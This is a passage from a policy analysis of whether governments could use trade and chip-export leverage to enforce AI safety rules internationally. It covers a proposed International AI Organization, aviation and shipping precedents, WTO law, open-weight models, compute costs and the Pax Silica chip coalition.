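Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a scheme that would give governments such a reason to regulate. They borrowed from the FATF and from the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. Their scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It would work like this:

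1. Governments create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which sets minimum safety standards in consultation with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country's regulator applies the standards to its own industry. In one version, regulators license the training of large models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres may not serve unlicensed developers.
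3. The IAIO examines whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It then certifies the country, not the individual companies.
4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs for AI to those countries.
5. After a transition period, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

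A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies. Governments with leading AI industries could inspect their own companies, which would reduce the risk of trade secrets leaking through an international body. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

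The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each government would rather let the others do the punishing. For example, ten members might each gain $30 million a year if an uncertified country adopted the standards, while banning its products would cost each of them $10 million a year. Nine bans would put almost as much pressure on the country as ten, so each member would rather keep trading and leave enforcement to the others, but if they all do so, there is no ban.

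Under the IAIO's rule, a member that kept trading would save its $10 million but lose its certificate, and the other nine members would then have to exclude its AI products from their markets. If access to those markets is worth $200 million a year to the member, it will enforce the ban. Members who wanted to be lenient would have to agree to change the rule, so leniency, rather than enforcement, would require collective action.

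The calculation changes if a large member leaves. Suppose the United States withdraws, and a ban on American AI would cost each remaining member $500 million a year. A member that gave up its certificate to avoid this cost would lose at most $200 million, so leaving would be cheaper. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could start a cascade that weakened or ended the scheme. The rule also works only if the IAIO will withdraw a powerful member's certificate, and seats reserved for leading AI countries would give those members a say in the decision.

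### Planes and ships

Aviation already has a scheme of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign government meets the standards. If the government falls short, the FAA can ban its airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues note that China and the EU have related policies.

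The FAA often freezes access instead of ending it. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023. In January 2014, facing a likely American downgrade, India's cabinet approved 75 more safety inspectors. The FAA downgraded India anyway, and restored its rating in April 2015. A well-run airline can't regain full access by maintaining its own planes, so it has to press its government to act, which can mean adding inspectors as well as changing the law.

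Shipping has a similar arrangement. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits governments, and countries enforce its standards at their ports. They can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. Port authorities in Europe and Canada publish white, grey and black lists of the countries where ships are registered, based on how often inspectors have detained those countries' ships. Ships from black-listed countries face more inspections, and ports can ban them after repeated detentions.

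Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of this improvement, so the figures don't show how much bans or ICAO audits contributed. The cases of Mexico and India are better evidence that governments respond to restrictions on their airlines.

### Finding the AI in a product

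A plane has to land and a ship has to dock, so officials know where each comes from and can stop it. AI is harder to detect. A Vietnamese furniture company might use a model trained in an uncertified country to design a chair, write the assembly instructions and plan deliveries. A customs officer can't tell which model the company used by inspecting the chair, and the company itself may not know which models its software suppliers use.

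Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to systems for certifying sustainable wood, in which companies document each stage from the forest to the shop, and to new methods for recording the origin of digital files. Governments could require importers to declare which models their suppliers used, and penalise them for lying. This might work for a large carmaker that already keeps records on thousands of parts, but it would be very difficult for a small furniture company. Inspectors would often have no way to check the declarations.

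A narrower ban could cover only models and software sold as AI products, but it would put much less pressure on countries that export little AI. Consider a country that exports $30 billion of clothing and furniture and $50 million of AI services each year. It would lose at most $50 million in sales if other countries banned only its AI products. Banning everything made with the help of uncertified AI could cost it much of the $30 billion, but customs officers can't enforce that ban. A government with so little to lose from the narrow ban might still join because joining would require little of it, or because it wants chips.

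The narrow ban would work better against a developer that had moved to that country to escape regulation. Such a developer probably wants customers in rich countries, and the ban would keep it from selling to them. The ban would do little to stop a criminal group, or a government building a model for its own use.

An AI product may cross a border without passing through customs. Someone in Munich can send a question to a model in an uncertified country and get an answer within seconds. The German government could tell internet providers to block the service or app stores to remove it, but some users would get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. A government can more easily stop a company from selling to businesses, because business customers sign contracts and pay through banks. If it did so by blocking payments, though, it would again be using the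 financial system to apply pressure.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not discriminate between one another's products without a good reason. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the import and export restrictions they propose would probably be legal. They assume that WTO law covers AI, which they admit is debatable, and rely on the first three grounds in the table. The fourth, public morals, is also in the WTO agreements, but the appendix does not discuss it.

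| Ground | What a government may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Restrict trade where this is necessary for protection | No arbitrary or disguised discrimination |
| Essential security | Take action that it "considers necessary" | Applies only in certain circumstances |
| Technical rules | Require imports to be safe or to meet security requirements | Should normally follow international standards |
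| Public morals | Restrict trade where this is necessary to protect them | No arbitrary or disguised discrimination |

To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. Trager and colleagues think that protecting people from dangerous AI would easily count as important. The other factors would depend on how the restrictions were designed, but they expect the restrictions to pass if they reduce the risks and follow internationally agreed standards. The IAIO could supply such standards, which would also help justify the restrictions as technical rules.

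The security exception lets a country take action it "considers necessary", but only in matters such as nuclear materials, the arms trade and a "war or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could check for itself whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did. A general worry about careless AI developers abroad would be much weaker grounds for invoking the exception.

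The WTO's public morals exception can justify some import bans. In 2014 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, accepted that the EU could ban seal products because of public concern about cruelty. But it faulted an exemption for indigenous hunters that in practice favoured Greenland over Canada. The EU could make a similar moral argument for banning apps that digitally undress people in photographs. It would be harder to justify banning a translation program on moral grounds because its home country has no AI regulator.

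A dispute about shrimp is the closest precedent for certifying countries. An American law banned shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body ruled against the United States, partly because it had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with turtle-safe equipment. The United States then agreed to admit such shipments and to certify countries whose own methods worked as well as American ones. The Appellate Body approved the revised scheme in 2001.

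Under Trager and colleagues' design, a developer whose model had passed every safety test could still be shut out because of its government's failings, as careful shrimp fishers once were. Members might escape legal consequences for this. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so governments that lose a case can now often stall it by appealing. Admitting well-tested models from uncertified countries would be legally safer, but the developers of those models would then have little reason to press their governments for better laws.

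## Do open weights and falling costs remove the leverage?

A developer in a country with no AI regulator can publish its model's weights, and anyone with an internet connection can download them. Users then don't need an account that a provider could close. Open weights therefore badly weaken a threat to withhold a model, but they weaken a threat to withhold chips much less, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on.

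### One server or a hundred thousand chips

Published weights give a government a capable model, but it still has to find the hardware to run that model for much of its population or to train the next one.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, its owner has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight H200s can hold the whole model with a little to spare.

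Many leading open models are about this size. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) all have models near or above a trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an article on new proposals from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion, so it would need at least two such servers at the same precision.

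Renting eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $384 a day, too little to attract an export official's attention. Eight chips may be enough for a criminal group or a spy agency. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

Serving a population takes far more hardware. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Large open models typically use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token, and an H200 performs 200 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of its rated speed. If 10 million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, the country needs about 930 chips, plus extra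 chips for busy hours. If a million office workers each have AI agents that use 10 million tokens a day, it needs about 46,000.

Training uses chips more efficiently, so the assumed rate is 400 trillion operations a second. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of how many operations it took to train two existing models. The estimate for Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, is speculative.

| Aim | Example | H200 chips needed |
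|---|---|---|
| Possess a model and use it on a small scale | A trillion-parameter model | 8 |
| Run a chatbot for a population | 10 million users | 930 |
| Run agents for an office workforce | 1 million workers | 46,000 |
| Train a leading open model | DeepSeek V4-Pro, in 100 days | 2,800 |
| Train a leading closed model of 2025 | Grok 4, in 100 days | 145,000 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the rows differ by much more than that. Chip controls can't stop a government from having an open model, and it could probably find enough smuggled or rented chips for a basic chatbot. It would struggle to find 46,000 chips for its office workers without a legal supplier. Frontier training depends most on chips, and open weights help with it only by giving the government a finished model to study and build on.

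### How long an open equivalent takes to arrive

A closed developer's leverage over a customer depends on how long the customer would have to wait for an open model of similar quality. Epoch AI estimates that the wait has averaged four months since January 2026.

Epoch AI got this figure by combining many test results into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and it counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag is six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

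Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April and scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). By best-estimate scores, it was at least five months behind.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Closed developers also sometimes withhold their best models, and the index can't include models that lack enough public results.

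In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber abilities alone. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and had them attack simulated company networks. Taking over one network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

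On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

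A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. On a personal web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the first closed model with the same score on another general index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general abilities | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
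| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general abilities | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

### What refusal costs the customer

If open models lag a closed model by L months and the closed model is worth d more each month, being refused access costs a country about L × d, as in the earlier nine-month example. At $5 million a month, that is $20 million for a four-month lag and $35 million for a seven-month lag. Waiting does not help a grey-listed country in the same way, because its banks do not get free dollar accounts after four months.

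If closed models keep improving, an excluded country suffers a monthly loss that depends on how far open models lag behind. Suppose each month's improvements add $1 million to the best model's monthly value. The country then loses $4 million a month with a four-month lag, and $10 million with the ten-month lag that AISI found for some models in 2025. Complying with an AI rule to keep access is worthwhile only if it costs the country less than that each month. The leverage is therefore proportional to the lag, and open weights would remove it only by catching up completely.

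For ordinary commercial work, d may already be small. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025.

The bound is too low when the first few months decide the outcome, as they can in cyber defence. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, and defenders without that access get none of it. A stock trader or a general can also lose badly to a rival whose model is only slightly better.

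The bound also fails if no open equivalent arrives. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI later tested together, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks and failed at the hardest levels. An average lag of four months offers little reassurance to a government that cares mainly about those levels.

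### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

Falling costs could weaken the leverage even if nobody published any weights, because more countries could afford to train good models themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Costs fall partly because hardware improves. Pilz and colleagues cite a study finding that the computing speed a dollar buys in processors used for AI doubles about every two years. Costs also fall because researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations, though estimates of this effect vary. For image recognition, one study found that the number of operations needed fell 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Another, with data up to 2022, found that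 it halved every nine months.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming hardware also keeps improving at its past rate.

| Halving time for operations needed | Cost falls each year by a factor of | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
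|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7.5 | $13 million | $240,000 |
| 8 months | 4 | $25 million | $1.6 million |
| 14 months | 2.6 | $39 million | $6 million |

Even at the slowest of these rates, in three years a small country or a medium-sized company could afford to train a model that costs $100 million today. But Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured progress came from methods that save a lot of computing in large training runs and much less in small ones. If they are right, a country with a modest budget gains less from new algorithms than the table implies.

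Estimates of how fast the price of using a model is falling disagree even more. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level, with a median of 50-fold. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later estimated a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. It attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and to competition, which reduces profit margins.

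The savings from using an open model varied widely in AISI's cyber tests. On short tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as the open model GLM-5.2 at $6.12. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, which a developer may set below cost to win customers.

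Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a country needs to run a fixed service. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the agents that needed 46,000 chips would need about 15,000 after one year and 5,000 after two. A country denied new chips could keep adding users with the hardware it has. The lack of new chips would hold it back only if it wanted agents as good as everyone else's, which many governments and businesses will want.

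### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the effect of falling costs with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations of computing, and the operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, a dollar buys more computing, and the same amount of computing yields better performance. It then costs less to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also produces better performance, which they call the performance effect. The access effect lets small developers do what only large ones could do before. But the performance effect helps the large ones too, so by the time small developers reach a given level of performance, the large ones have already surpassed it.

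Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a training run, a small country spends $10 million, and costs fall by a factor of four each year. After about 3.3 years, the country's $10 million buys what $1 billion buys now (4^3.3 ≈ 100), so the country can match the leader's model from today. But by then the leader's next $1 billion also buys a hundred times as much, so the country is still 3.3 years behind. If the leader increases its spending faster than the country does, as Pilz and colleagues say large developers have done, the gap grows.

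In this example, falling costs alone leave the country 40 months behind, ten times the lag that Epoch AI measured for open models. Open models lag less because developers with a lot of compute train them, sometimes with the help of distillation, and then give them away. Any country could download GLM-5.3 in 2026, even though most could not have trained it. A customer who is refused access therefore depends mainly on other developers publishing their models, because waiting until it can afford to train its own would take much longer.

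Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a postal service gains almost nothing from a better one. As more everyday work reaches that ceiling, governments will have fewer reasons to fear losing access to the best model. Those that remain will mostly involve contests, where an army or an intelligence service needs to be better than its rivals.

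### Who publishes the weights

Most developers of the leading open models in 2026 are Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scored about 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index than gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models OpenAI published in August 2025.

Even rich American allies now rely on Chinese weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* cites Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it came out in March and had received money from a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

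Nobody can take these weights back once a developer has published them. AISI notes that people can copy them, remove their safeguards and run them on unmonitored private systems. The developer can change the licence for later versions, stop issuing improvements or close its own API, but Rakuten's copy of DeepSeek V3 would keep working.

Beijing can affect later releases, and its intentions are unclear. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The same month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech. Webster concludes that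 the government has yet to decide how to balance the two aims.

On 16 October MOFCOM and China's science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
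3. It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, according to ChinaTalk, and the largest Chinese training runs used roughly a fifth as much computing. Kimi K3 and three other models had passed the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and counts several kinds of ranking, including rankings by how often customers use a model.

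The draft exempts technology that is already public, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Weights already online would therefore stay outside the controls, and ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. Exporters might get automatic permission for open-source releases of restricted technology, but the government could later refuse permission.

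Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register with MOFCOM before transferring any of the listed technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this process for open release and foreign licensing by 22 October. The ministry was therefore still letting at least two big developers publish. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply but has chosen not to for now. The changes were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

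Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models. If other developers do the same, open models will keep improving at office work but fall further behind in the cyber abilities that made governments want Mythos.

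The draft would require a licence to run a restricted model on servers abroad, but it would not restrict foreign use of Chinese models through APIs and apps. A foreign company that now runs its own copy of a Chinese model might have to use an API for the next version, and the Chinese provider could close its account. Beijing would then have the kind of control over foreign users that Washington exercised when it made Anthropic switch off Fable 5.

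If every developer stopped publishing weights, open models' lag behind closed ones would grow by a month each month. After a year, a country refused access to closed models would be 16 months behind instead of four, and it would eventually have to rely on its own training. But nearly every developer would have to stop. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, mentions that Nvidia and other companies are working with developers to release more open models. Nvidia has an obvious reason to do so, since free models give people something to run on its chips. Washington's leverage over models therefore depends heavily on decisions that Chinese officials and a few companies make for their own reasons.

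### What cash and stablecoins did to the dollar system

Cash has always been the dollar system's version of open weights. According to Federal Reserve figures from 2021, foreigners held over $950 billion in dollar banknotes, roughly half of the total. Correspondent banks can't refuse cash payments because they never learn of them, yet cash has not freed governments from the pressure of FATF listings.

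The main reason is scale. A million dollars in hundred-dollar notes weighs about 10 kilograms, so the Kenyan importer could send the money to Bangkok in a suitcase. But a year of trade between Russia and China, at $245 billion, would take 2,450 tonnes of notes. A smuggler can manage with cash, but it works badly at the scale of a country, and a single server running an open model has much the same limitation. Stablecoins weigh nothing, but their users still need exchanges with bank accounts, just as most users of open models still need chips that someone else supplies.

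Published or leaked model weights are harder to control than stablecoins or cash. Tether can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, but DeepSeek can't disable a model that someone has downloaded. And a holder can spend a banknote only once, while any number of governments and criminal groups can use the same weights at the same time.

Cash holds its value better than a downloaded model, though. A hundred-dollar note will buy nearly as much in a year as it does now, but a copy of Kimi K3 will be a year further behind the frontier. Its owner can keep using it for work it already does well, but to keep up with rivals will need new weights from a developer still willing to publish them, and probably more chips.

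## Would governments use the leverage to enforce AI rules, and could they sustain it?

Washington already decides which countries may buy advanced chips, and on what terms. To follow the FATF's example, it would have to make sales conditional on the buyer's government adopting and enforcing rules on AI. So far American officials have mostly wanted other things.

### Chips in return for security

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) distinguishes three aims of AI export policy: control, promotion and leverage. Control means keeping the most powerful chips and models at home or with close allies. Promotion means selling them as widely as possible so that the exporting country's companies lead the market. Leverage means trading access for concessions from other governments. These aims conflict because a government loses sales when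 it withholds chips and wins no concessions when it sells them unconditionally.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the fullest attempt to combine all three. Its legal text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, though companies had until May to comply with most of it. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy nothing. About 120 countries in between faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Carnegie describes the terms for this middle group:

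| What the buyer or its government did | What it could get |
|---|---|
| A company placed a small order | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence |
| A company applied for a licence | Part of a national cap of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027 |
| The government signed an agreement with Washington | A national cap of 100,000 |
| A cloud company met strict security and reporting standards | More than the cap, but not the very largest data centres |

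By the earlier estimates, 50,000 of these chips could run AI agents for about a million office workers, but training Grok 4 in 100 days would take nearly three times as many. So a government with AI ambitions had a reason to sign.

The rule's terms were public and applied to many countries at once, much like the FATF's standards. But the rule did not mention any way for a country to move from the middle group to the top one. Carnegie recommended that Washington tell governments promotion was possible but not specify the reforms required, so that it kept its bargaining power. The FATF's action plans, by contrast, let a government work out what compliance will involve.

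The rule's opponents included the countries it was meant to influence and the companies whose products gave it force. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. The formal rescission on 19 November 2026 also abolished the programme for approving trusted data centres in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nobody therefore knows how many governments would have changed their laws to get another 50,000 chips.

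### Chips in return for money

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with countries separately. Carnegie had warned that dozens of such deals would overwhelm the officials responsible. Biden's officials had needed months to help broker an agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, and never reached a wider one with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Trump reached an agreement with the UAE in May 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, licences for Nvidia and its competitor Cerebras to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia required the buyers to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent on it at home.

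On those terms, the backers of a $10 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi would have to invest another $10 billion in the United States. Tom's Hardware describes this as effectively doubling the cost, which overstates it, since the backers would own whatever they built in America. They would still need the capital, though, and the UAE's state investment funds have plenty. A government like Kenya's could not meet the same condition, however well it regulated AI.

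In February 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have extended this approach. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have received quick approval, while larger buyers would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. Anyone planning a cluster of 200,000 or more would probably have needed an agreement between governments and would have had to invest in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March. In November it introduced a licence requirement for the UAE but exempted transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

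CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance* proposes a different condition for access to advanced chips. The United States would license them only to countries that promised to settle their exports of AI services in dollars or dollar-backed stablecoins. The proposal is modeled on the 1974 arrangement that helped keep Saudi oil sales in dollars. If a hospital in Berlin paid for a diagnosis by an AI system in Abu Dhabi, the payment would add to demand for dollars. The existing agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia contain no such promise.

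CSIS suggests that a $10 billion data centre could support $50–100 billion of AI exports a year. That looks very optimistic, since it implies annual sales of five to ten times the investment. A country could also install the chips and later start accepting payment in yuan. If the plan worked, chips would do more to support the dollar's chokepoint than to create a new one.

None of these arrangements required a foreign government to regulate AI for safety. The Diffusion Rule offered access to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. But the conditions were mainly meant to protect chips and weights from theft or diversion. A data centre could have met them while renting its machines to a developer that never tested its models.

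A partial exception is the agreement that accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42. Microsoft said it committed both companies, with assurances to their governments, to developing and deploying AI responsibly, but it did not bind the UAE's other developers. CSIS also mentions safety, but it lists participation in "AI safety protocols" among the rewards for joining its dollar scheme.

A safety condition would not be hard to administer, since inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also ask for test results. But the US government would first have to value those results more than investment, money or help against smuggling.

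### Which allies Washington needs

The United States could order Nvidia to stop supplying a country that had no AI regulator. For most countries this would be a serious threat even if no ally helped, because Huawei has few chips to spare. Washington needs its allies mainly to stop China from making enough chips to supply those countries.

China would gain most from a change of Dutch policy, because only ASML sells EUV machines. Japan supplies other chipmaking machines and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits. South Korean companies could relieve Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If Taiwan and TSMC broke with Washington, Huawei could have its processors made in the world's best factories instead of SMIC's.

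The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over much of this trade, but enforcing it against unwilling allies would be risky. Carnegie warned that Japan and the Netherlands could delay their cooperation or even remove existing restrictions, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly.

The Match Act, a US bill, is testing how far allies will go in restricting chipmaking equipment. It would give the US government 150 days to determine whether allied restrictions matched its own. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed, Washington would impose controls on older lithography machines as well as the most advanced.

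The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. ASML's finance chief argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML also has money at stake, since 29.1% of its 2025 sales came from China.

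The European Union sided with the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and France's trade minister said all the EU's instruments remained available, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Global Times and Xinhua have an interest in publicising rifts between Western countries, but Zhang's article, published by an outlet hostile to Beijing, also reports the Dutch objections.

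European governments restrict chip exports when they make the decision themselves. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the EU extended its controls on 20 November 2026 to more chipmaking equipment and to less powerful data-centre chips, including those with a total processing performance (TPP) as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The EU made these additions outside the main international export-control bodies, where any member can block a decision. Russia belongs to one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and has reportedly used its veto. A body that enforced AI rules would face the same problem if it admitted every important country and decided by consensus.

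### What Pax Silica has agreed

The closest thing to a chip coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (ITIF, 2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank. The Netherlands joined on 23 June while lobbying against the Match Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The EU signed two days later.

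The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and models, and to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of coordinating how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The declaration sets no standard for a country's AI laws and provides for no inspections.

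In November 2026 the partners signed a further accord, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect*. They committed to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technologies, and to working groups on weak points in the supply chain. The accord gives them a basis for controlling technology jointly, but again doesn't cover how members regulate their own developers.

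By contrast, the signatories of a companion document, the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, say they aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". That phrase leaves room for safety rules, but a government that wanted to avoid them could cite it. Thirty-five countries had signed the statement by August, ten more than had signed the declaration.

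In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The FATF's mandate isn't legally binding either, but the FATF regularly assesses each member against agreed standards and publishes the results, which Pax Silica does not do.

The partners can't count on steady access either. When they met in Washington in June, Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline because of the US order against foreign users. The November chip rule then hurt two of the seven founding signatories. It put Singapore on the list of five countries whose imports need licences, and it excluded advanced-chip designers headquartered in Israel from a category of trusted companies. Holland & Knight expects those designers to face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval.

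If the coalition adopted a safety condition, its members would value it differently. The Netherlands restricts some sales to China because it fears for its own security, but it would find it harder to justify giving up a fifth of ASML's revenue over Chinese regulators' failure to test models properly. The EU, however, might like a rule that put the same burden on foreign competitors as the AI Act already puts on European developers.

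### China's answer

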